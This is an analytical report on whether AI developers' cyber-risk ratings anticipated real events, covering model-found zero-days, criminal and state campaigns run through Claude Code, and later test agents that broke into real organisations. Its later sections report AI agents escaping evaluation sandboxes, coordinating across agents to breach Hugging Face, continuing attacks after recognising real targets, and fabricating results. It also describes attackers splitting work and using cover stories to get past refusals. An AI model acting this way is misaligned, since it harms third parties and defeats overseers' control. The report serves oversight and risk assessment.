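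If the model had the same 5% chance of success per attempt in every project, thirty independent attempts would have succeeded in about 79% of them (1 − 0.95³⁰). The actual figure was less than half that, so some projects must have been much harder than others. The results would fit a chance of about 15% per attempt in a third of the projects and almost no chance in the rest, where repeated attempts would rarely help.

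Anthropic puts the cost of thirty attempts at a known flaw at about $45. If looking for new flaws costs the same, trying each project once costs about $30 for every project in which the model finds something, and trying each project thirty times costs about $136. A criminal who will take any victim would therefore do better to try many programs once each. An attacker who needs a way into one particular program has to keep trying, so the 33% success rate with thirty attempts is the relevant figure. A developer that tested its model with one attempt per project would see only the 5% success rate, and could much more easily justify a low rating.

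The AI Cyber Challenge final had already shown that automated systems could find flaws in large amounts of code. DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*. The organisers prohibited human interaction with the systems, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems analysed 54 million lines of code and found 54 of 70 planted flaws. They also found 18 real ones, compared with one in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA marks one of the 18 as a "replay", so only 17 may be new.

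The results can't be attributed to any single model. The teams used several language models, including Claude, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes an organiser, Carney, saying that they combined the models with traditional ways of analysing programs. The teams spent $359,000 on models and computing, of which only $82,000 went on the systems' 1.9 million queries to language models. The scoring rewarded accuracy and proof that a flaw existed, which gave teams a reason to discard false reports. However, proving a flaw only requires triggering it, which is often far easier than writing an exploit.

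The systems used a mix of models, so their results cannot be strictly matched with any rating. Under loose matching, Google's alert came 91 to 114 days before DARPA announced the results. All of OpenAI's models were still below High at the time. That rating was consistent with the final, where teams automated the discovery of real flaws but did not have to exploit them.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day OpenAI first treated a model as High. Anthropic also announced that day that the model had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's testers gave the model standard tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no specialised instructions. An Anthropic employee or an outside researcher checked each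 flaw.

Outsiders could not easily confirm the total of 500 flaws, which rested on Anthropic's own checks. The Hacker News (2026) named three of the affected projects as Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF. Two weeks later, in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, Malcolm (2026) told an open-source security mailing list that the three published flaws did not appear to have CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for known vulnerabilities. Two of the flaws did not appear in released versions of the software. He wondered whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about the flaws' importance. Anthropic had only begun reporting the flaws, so the missing CVE numbers do not show that they were minor.

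Anthropic's work on the Firefox web browser has better outside support. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, the first after twenty minutes. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic's researchers checked the early findings by hand until Mozilla encouraged them to send everything in bulk.

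Mozilla received 112 reports from the model's scan of nearly 6,000 files. Anthropic later said Mozilla had confirmed all of them as true positives, but Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge that some had no relevance to security. Both statements can be correct if a true positive means any real bug. Only about one report in five led to a recognised vulnerability, if each vulnerability came from a separate report.

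Anthropic then asked the model to exploit the flaws. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do after breaking into one part of the program. Opus 4.6 could find serious flaws in well-tested software with little help, but its results on Firefox fell far short of automated exploitation.

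The CyberGym results gave a relevant warning 125 days before the February announcement. They showed an older Anthropic model finding new flaws in a third of projects. The results and the announcement concerned the same developer and the same step of an attack, and a maintainer could have inferred from the results that many more reports were coming. The real lead was shorter than 125 days because Opus 4.6 found the first of the 500 flaws before the announcement, but Anthropic does not say when.

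### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The researchers compared it with Opus 4.6 in two experiments. One repeated the Firefox exploitation test. In the other, the models made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and the researchers graded the worst crash.

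| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Less serious crashes | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| More serious crashes | 1 | A handful |
| Complete control of the program's execution | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced about twice as many of the less serious crashes as Opus 4.6. The gap was far larger in exploitation, the skill Opus 4.6 had lacked. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this work, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

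People contributed little to most of the searches. The researchers put the model in an isolated computing environment with a program's source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. Separate copies of the model searched different files, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other problems. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

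In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote a complete exploit without human help. The system's file-sharing server accepted up to 400 bytes into a space that held only 96, so the excess could overwrite neighbouring memory and redirect the program. The attack was too long for one message, so the model split it into six. The exploit gave anyone who could reach the server over a network full control of it without a password. An outside company showed that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

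Mythos Preview also had limits. It found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no remote exploit. Its only successful kernel exploits raised the privileges of someone who already had an account on the machine. Nearly a dozen of these combined two to four flaws. Researchers worked with the model to make its first versions of some browser exploits more damaging.

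Carlini and colleagues estimate that the model had found thousands of other flaws of high or critical severity. Expert contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic sends its reviewers the flaws it considers most severe, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not publish the details and instead published hashes, short codes computed from its private reports. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the hash to check that the company has not altered the report since publishing the hash. Until then, the hash is no evidence that the exploit works. AISI's range tests later in April gave independent evidence of the model's hacking ability, although they measured a different skill.

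Anthropic's researchers found the vulnerabilities while testing what Mythos Preview could do, so the tests gave no advance warning of them. Anthropic published the test results and the discoveries at the same time, several weeks after the first discoveries.

Anthropic had issued one relevant forecast before the announcement. On 6 March, 32 days earlier, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that the gap between models' ability to find flaws and to exploit them was unlikely to last very long. The forecast was good, though it had no deadline. But Carlini and colleagues describe their findings as the work of "the past month", so Anthropic may already have been testing Mythos Preview, or about to start, when it published the forecast. The negative finding about Opus 4.6 was not a failed forecast, because it concerned a different model and Anthropic had said that it might soon be out of date.

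The announcement was more useful as a warning about what other people might soon do. Anthropic offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and committed $100 million in usage credits to them and other participants. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons for the restriction. Unlike OpenAI's High rating in February, the warning therefore reached the public while most attackers still could not use the model.

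### A zero-day exploit developed by criminals

On 11 May 2026, Google announced that criminals had developed a zero-day exploit with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls this the first such case the group had identified. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. The attacker still needed a valid username and password.

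The criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google told the software's maker, and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably also interfered with the exploit. The case is good evidence that attackers had such an exploit, but not that anyone broke into a system with it.

Google has high confidence that an AI model helped both find the flaw and write the exploit. The script contained long, teaching-style comments and an invented severity score, which are strong signs that a model wrote it. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because the criminals could have found it themselves and asked a model only for the code. Google also notes that the flaw was a logic error, because the programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the login rules. Traditional tools tend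 to overlook such errors, and language models are good at spotting them. It is therefore plausible that a model found this one, though a person reading the code could also have noticed the contradiction.

Google does not name the model, so the exploit cannot be matched definitively to any rating. The group does not believe the criminals used Google's Gemini, and Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* reports that the group also considers Claude Mythos unlikely. The criminals may have used another hosted model or one they downloaded.

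Under loose matching, several warnings came before the disclosure. About a year earlier (369 days), NCSC forecast that AI would help attackers find and exploit flaws. OpenAI first treated a model as High 95 days before the disclosure, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 34 days before it. These figures are maximum lead times because Google did not publish when the criminals developed the exploit. NCSC's 2025 forecast very probably came before the exploit, but the criminals may have had a working script before the Mythos announcement.

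Google reports that APT45, a North Korean state hacking group, also used AI to study vulnerabilities, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued flaws and check exploits for them. This could make unpatched systems easier to attack, but the flaws were already known, so it is not a second case of an AI-built zero-day.

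## Comparing ratings with intrusions by criminals and states

In June 2025, Anthropic identified a criminal who was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations and extort money from them. Three months later, it detected a Chinese state group using the same tool for espionage. Anthropic had reported in May that its Claude 4 models showed no catastrophically risky cyber capabilities, and OpenAI did not treat any model as High in cyber capability until February 2026. The evaluations may well have warned of these two campaigns too late or not at all.

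### The extortion case

Claude Code lets a Claude model write programs and run commands on a computer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published on 27 August, describes how the criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data, threatened to publish it, and demanded sums from $75,000 to around $500,000 in Bitcoin.

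The criminal gave Claude Code standing instructions that included a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code then searched for exposed systems, helped the criminal move through the victims' networks, and disguised malicious programs as ordinary ones. It also sorted the stolen records, used financial data to estimate how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes.

Anthropic's account of who was in charge changed. In August it wrote that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, when Anthropic reported a more autonomous case, it wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" in the earlier one. Both descriptions can be true if the model carried out most steps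 while a person chose the victims and told it to go on. But the August wording makes the case look much closer to OpenAI's High threshold, which covers automated operations.

The two reports also give conflicting dates. The August report places the 17 victims in "just the last month", while the November report dates the findings to June. On 15 July, Anthropic published its statement that Claude models were approaching human-level offence in some scenarios. If Anthropic identified the criminal in June, the statement came 15 to 44 days later, too late to be a warning. If the attacks all fell in the month before 27 August, the statement came at least 12 days before them. June is more likely, because Anthropic may have drafted the August text weeks before publishing it.

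Anthropic had described attacks much like these in its May system card for Claude 4. One scenario under its informal ASL-3 level for cyber was a substantial increase in small-scale attacks by unsophisticated criminals. Anthropic put the direct cost of all cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If all 17 victims had received a demand for $500,000, the demands would have totaled $8.5 million, less than 0.01% of the lower figure. Victims can lose far more than the ransom, but one criminal's campaign is too small to show a substantial increase. The campaign does show that a Claude model could help with such attacks within about two months of the card's publication.

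### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the second case. Anthropic detected the group, which it calls GTG-1002, in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It disclosed the campaign on 13 November. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

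The attackers built a framework that divided each campaign into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. A person chose the target. Claude studied it, looked for weaknesses, prepared an exploit and reported back, and a person then decided whether to attack. Once inside, Claude explored the network, tried stolen passwords and sorted data by its intelligence value. People authorised access to particularly sensitive systems and decided which data to take.

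Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which would leave people with 10 to 20% and reduce their labour by a factor of five to ten. This agrees with Klein's estimate, reported in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. But both estimates come from Anthropic, which does not explain how it measured Claude's share.

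Two examples in Anthropic's report allow a rough check. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. The person's share of the time was therefore between 1% and 14%. But these figures exclude the time the attackers spent building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. The group might have saved little labour against a single target, but it gained more by reusing the framework against 30.

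Anthropic also revised one of its claims about speed. In a thread on the forum Tildes, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a user quoted Anthropic's summary post as claiming that the AI made thousands of requests per second. In the later version, Anthropic describes thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second", which is a far lower rate but still faster than a person could work. Anthropic also writes in that post that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

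Most of the group's tools were ordinary open-source programs for testing security, and its own software mainly connected them to Claude. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check all of its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

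In December 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High partly because it considered even occasional mistakes incompatible with attacks at scale. A month earlier, Anthropic had described a group that broke into several organisations using a model that often made mistakes. OpenAI's rating may still have been right, because it was judging whether a model could work without human checks. But an attacker willing to check the model's work for a few minutes at each stage does not need a consistent model.

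### Dating the warnings against GTG-1002

Anthropic has not published when GTG-1002 first entered a victim's network, so mid-September is only the latest possible date. Klein told CyberScoop that the group kept office hours, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. CyberScoop does not name the holiday, though its name might have helped to date the start of the campaign.

Taking 15 September as the date of detection, the intervals are as follows.

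| Public statement | Days before detection | Days before disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Google's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 April to 9 May 2025 | +129 to +152 | +188 to +211 |
| NCSC's forecast, 7 May 2025 | +131 | +190 |
| Negative finding on Claude 4, May 2025 | +107 to +137 | +166 to +196 |
| Anthropic's assessment of Claude 4, 15 July 2025 | +62 | +121 |
| Anthropic's "inflection point" post, 3 October 2025 | −18 | +41 |
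| OpenAI's first forecast of High, 18 November 2025 | −64 | −5 |
| OpenAI's first High rating, 5 February 2026 | −143 | −84 |

Anthropic detected the attackers nearly four months after the Claude 4 card and nearly five months before OpenAI treated a model as High. The attackers were active before Anthropic noticed them, so the positive intervals in the detection column are upper limits on the lead time, and OpenAI's lag was more than 143 days.

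The post of 3 October came too late to warn of GTG-1002. It appeared 41 days before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, but Anthropic had already detected the group by then and had probably finished its ten-day investigation. The post mentions espionage against telecommunications networks by an actor with Chinese characteristics. This may have been another case, because telecommunications is not among the sectors Anthropic listed for GTG-1002.

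Google's alert is the best of the earlier warnings, if a warning about another developer's model counts. Klein's estimate that one operator did the work of about ten people is close to the factor of ten in Google's critical capability level at the time. But the estimate covers only labour, leaves out the framework, and concerns a campaign whose damage nobody has made public. GTG-1002 can hardly be treated as proof that Google's level had been reached, though the alert was right about the direction and roughly right about the timing.

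The GTG-1002 attack is consistent with the NCSC's forecast that advanced attacks would still need skilled people. But the attack needed human approval at only a few points, so a company reassured by the forecast would have been badly prepared.

### Whether the Claude 4 card missed the campaign

The argument that the card was a miss starts with Anthropic's definition of its informal ASL-3 level, which a model reached if it could "substantially uplift unsophisticated actors or scale out elite actors". Anthropic explained that elite attackers might run many operations in parallel, possibly using supporting software with expert knowledge built in. GTG-1002 did almost exactly this. Someone who read both the definition and the finding of no catastrophic capability would naturally have inferred that Claude could not yet give attackers this kind of help. If loose matching allows that inference, the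 card was a miss.

Anthropic also had a test that resembled the campaign. With Carnegie Mellon University, it had set up three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each, which a model attacked using specialised software. Anthropic called these tests its most realistic assessment of the risk from autonomous cyber operations. But the card reports only that Opus 4 generally did better on them than the older Sonnet 3.7. It gives no scores, so readers could not tell how close Opus 4 was to being useful in a campaign like GTG-1002's. Anthropic did not run the tests on Sonnet 4.

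Under strict matching, the case for calling this a miss is much weaker. Anthropic had ruled out only catastrophic capabilities, and it did not say in the card whether the models had reached the informal ASL-3 level for cyber. It also noted that a model able to explore a network and test ideas on its own "could meaningfully augment expert capabilities", and Opus 4 had solved half of the network challenges.

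It is also unclear which model the attackers used. The report on GTG-1002 names Claude Code, which can run different Claude models. By September, Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, which the May system card did not cover. If the attackers used Opus 4.1, Anthropic's finding about Claude 4 was about a different model.

The strict reading fits the definition of a miss better, since Anthropic had not judged the relevant ability absent. The evaluation still deserves only limited credit, because Anthropic had foreseen this type of attack and built a test for it, but a likely victim could have learned almost nothing about it from the published conclusion. GTG-1002 is best recorded as an event without a clear warning from the model's developer, though earlier warnings from Google and NCSC match it loosely.

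### Outside researchers' doubts

Many security researchers distrusted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that let others look for the same intruder. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. An academic likewise wrote in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that the report lacked the hard evidence that good incident reports include. A security specialist known as djnn argued that outsiders could verify very little of the report, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

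Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other organisations with which it had agreements. This may have helped some defenders, but the public still cannot use those indicators to check the account. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, has an entry called *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, which adds no evidence from victims or other investigators. It attributes the campaign more cautiously, to an actor with a "likely China nexus".

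Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated. Standard tools have automated scanning and password testing for years, so a model that merely starts those tools might do a large share of the steps without saving much labour. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% doesn't show how much labour Claude saved, because it compares Claude's work with the operators' and not with what the same people could have done using ordinary automation. The number of successful intrusions doesn't show this either, because a handful out of 30 could be better or worse than such a group normally manages.

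Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Anthropic says the attackers lied about their purpose and hid it by splitting up the work. The Melbourne academic found that Claude Code refused a direct request for a hacking program, but noted that people have used role-play to get around such refusals since the first days of ChatGPT. Tentler's objection is therefore weaker than Easterly's. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports a related doubt about whether agents could yet carry out tasks with many steps without human input. This doubt is compatible with a campaign in which people approved each stage.

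Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The Stack also cites a 2024 claim by Anthropic's head of security that an earlier model could find complex vulnerabilities. Sean Heelan, who later found the Linux flaw with o3, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented its example. A commercial motive and a past mistake are good reasons to want corroboration, but not evidence that the GTG-1002 campaign did not happen.

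Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use Claude, which made detection likely, when it could have used a private model. She suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude did the work better than the models they could run themselves. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

Anthropic's account is probably reliable about what the operators asked Claude to do, because the company could read the requests. It is less reliable about how much Claude's help mattered to the result. That uncertainty also makes the Claude 4 card harder to judge. The campaign hardly contradicts the card if Claude mostly ran familiar tools for skilled people, as the critics say, but Anthropic's evaluation four months earlier looks much worse if the campaign was a fundamental shift, as the company says.

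Thirteen days after the disclosure, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify, citing both the campaign's autonomy and the model's fabrications. The hearing took place on 17 December (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2025).

### What other investigators saw in 2025

OpenAI's October 2025 threat report described more modest misuse. Attackers had used OpenAI's models to write, among other things, basic prototypes of the software that controls infected machines. OpenAI considered these prototypes typical of low- to medium-quality malware. This fits the below-High ratings its models had at the time.

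The security company Volexity published independent evidence on 8 October. It concluded with high confidence that UTA0388, a group it believed to be linked to China, was using language models in its operations. Volexity based this on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on decisions that made no sense for a human attacker. It acknowledged that no single clue could prove the group had used a model.

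An incident responder usually sees only what happened on the victim's machines, and a model that runs the same open-source tools as a person leaves much the same traces. This may partly explain why Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, while Anthropic reported an AI-run campaign in the same year. Volexity could recognise the model's work partly by its mistakes, so a more capable model would be harder to spot. Evidence from victims may therefore become less informative as models improve.

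### Intrusions disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the methods of GTG-1002 spread to other attackers. The report came out on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse.

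| Attacker | Reported reach | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Ran much of the phishing and data theft, and rebuilt malware that security products had detected |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | About 200 organisations' data stolen through one software supplier | Did nearly all the work in one mass theft of login tokens |
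| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for new flaws and developed exploits around the clock |
| French-speaking hacktivist | At least 14 of 42 targets entered | Managed other agents, and helped build an exploit for an undocumented flaw |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Repeated one successful method against each company |

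Some of these attackers built their own frameworks, and others downloaded public ones. GTG-1002 needed skilled people to build its framework, which Klein called the hardest part. Public frameworks remove much of that work. Two members of the Hunan group were undergraduates. The hacktivist worked alone and ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

Humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also reports that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises. More automation let attackers handle more victims at lower cost, but it did not necessarily make each intrusion more serious.

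Some outside evidence supports these accounts. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on the method the Russian group had used to reach hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi suppliers. The report makes it very likely that the intrusions happened, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the work AI did.

Anthropic does not give a start date for most of the cases. A case from this period could have begun as early as December 2025 or as late as August 2026, which is anywhere from 66 days before to 207 days after OpenAI's High rating on 5 February. Anthropic dates the hacktivist's campaign more narrowly, to spring 2026. If that means March to May, the campaign came 24 to 115 days after the rating.

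In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise came well after the High rating, but it could consist largely of better phishing and faster scripting, neither of which would meet the High threshold.

### Whether the High rating's warning has come true

OpenAI's rating applied to GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's cases involve Claude, so none of the cases is a strict match. Under loose matching, the question is whether the attackers had models that met either part of the High threshold.

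The best evidence on automated operations comes from the affiliates of ShinyHunters. In one operation, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, an intruder went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. These cases clearly show automation at scale, but they are weaker evidence of success against good security. OpenAI's threshold requires "reasonably hardened targets", and most of these intrusions began with stolen credentials. An attacker with a valid login has already passed many of the defences that make a target hard.

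The Hunan group comes closest to the other part, the automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product. It also attacked government organisations' network equipment with exploits from the same research, but Anthropic does not report that the group got into any victim's network through the new flaws.

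The hacktivist broke into at least four victims' sites using an exploit, developed with Claude, for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. This went further than the AI-built exploit that Google announced in May 2026, which nobody is known to have used successfully. But the case is weak evidence of automation, because the hacktivist and Claude developed the exploit together and Anthropic does not say which of them found the flaw.

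No single case therefore proves that attackers had everything the High threshold describes, but together the cases make it likely that they had much of it by August 2026. Sceptics can argue that AI only made familiar crimes easier to commit, and Anthropic writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. High is about removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, so this objection is weaker here than it would be against a claim that the models were Critical, since one route to that level requires novel strategies.

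GTG-1002 had automated much of its work at least 143 days before OpenAI's High rating, so the rating was late for large-scale automation with human approval. It may have been early for attackers' automated discovery of new flaws, but the missing dates make this uncertain.

None of these cases has involved the severe harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. NCSC's November forecast about ransomware and critical British infrastructure also places a major AI-powered attack in the future.

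Anthropic also found no intrusions that used its Mythos or Fable models, which were more capable than the ones in these cases. Safeguards and restricted access plausibly explain this. The Russian-speaking extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

Attackers may soon no longer need to steal access to AI models. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, which allegedly sought to improve its Qwen models by copying Claude's abilities. Alibaba did not immediately comment. If such copying transfers hacking skill to models that people can download, attackers could later use that skill where no AI company can see them.

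## Comparing ratings with break-ins by developers' own AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. No criminal or spy had directed them. By 4 August, Anthropic and AISI had each reported that models in their cyber tests had also acted against real organisations.

What would count as a warning is less clear in these cases. Developers' cyber thresholds mostly describe what a model could do for a person who wants to attack someone. A developer can correctly judge that its model is able to break into a company without knowing whether the model will do so during a test.

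### Anthropic's models and three organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered three organisations' real systems. The earliest cases date from April. The models were attempting capture-the-flag tasks in an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

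Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious effect. In four runs, it attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and each time it continued after recognising that the company was real. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's web application, but stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

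The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not exploit any complex flaws. The public had known for some time that Claude could do this. In 2025, Anthropic reported two campaigns in which attackers used Claude to break into organisations. Its "inflection point" post of 3 October 2025 came at least 180 days before the first of the new cases. Under loose matching, that is ample warning, although the post could not have been about these three models.

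The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so without that disclosure the break-ins might still be unknown.

### What OpenAI's agents reached

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program. They worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network. On 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet.

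Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live platform. They gained the equivalent of an administrator's access to one cluster of machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, when the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and said so publicly the next day. The evidence for this attack is much better than for GTG-1002, a 2025 espionage campaign, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently.

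*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside researchers found in six days of work at OpenAI on behalf of METR. They estimate that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and because some of the activity was missing from their data. They did not check OpenAI's own report.

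Another case involving OpenAI became public in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Help Net Security does not name the model, so the break-in can be matched only loosely to OpenAI's ratings.

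### Pairing the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's ratings

Two models took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained this research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, and the company never intended to release it. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol itself. One of its agents repeated a known technique to run code on a Hugging Face worker but could not get any further. Others read small amounts of private data.

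OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February, 156 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. In the attack, the agents found unknown flaws, exploited them and ran an entire intrusion without a person's help. This fits the two ways a model can qualify as High better than any of the criminal cases of 2026 do. The match with the February rating is loose, because that rating was for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not one of the models in the attack. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, but Sol played only a small part in the attack, and its rating strictly applies only to that part. As far as is known, the research model had no public rating before the attack, and outsiders had no reason to know that it existed.

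The comparison is harder for the Critical rating. Twenty-seven days after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It confirmed the rating 52 days after the attack began. If the agents had already shown Critical ability in July, both statements were late.

This view has some merit. OpenAI concluded that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of the second route to Critical. Nobody had given the agents the goal of entering Hugging Face. The abilities also overlap, since OpenAI reports that Astra found two zero-days during a test and used them in one exploit.

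But Astra did not take part in the Hugging Face attack. The agents that carried it out got in partly by using login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. They also helped each other, and Wijk and colleagues found that they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. OpenAI's first route to a Critical rating also requires exploits for many hardened critical systems, while these agents concentrated on one software product and one company.

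GPT-5.6 Sol's later failures on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, show the same difficulty. They are good evidence about a single agent but would have been a poor guide to what hundreds of agents of similar size could do to a real company with leaked credentials.

Under loose matching, the attack therefore counts as a lead for the High rating. The intervals of 27 and 52 days should not count as lags, because neither the model nor the capability clearly matches.

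On 19 July, 19 days before the August announcement, a model from Astra's family gained administrator's rights over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure during a separate test run. The later stages of its training, which shape much of a model's behaviour, differed from Astra's. The model also relied on keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, so its success is weak evidence of Critical ability.

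### Ability and tendency

The chance that a test run ends in a break-in can be written roughly as

p = o × t × s,

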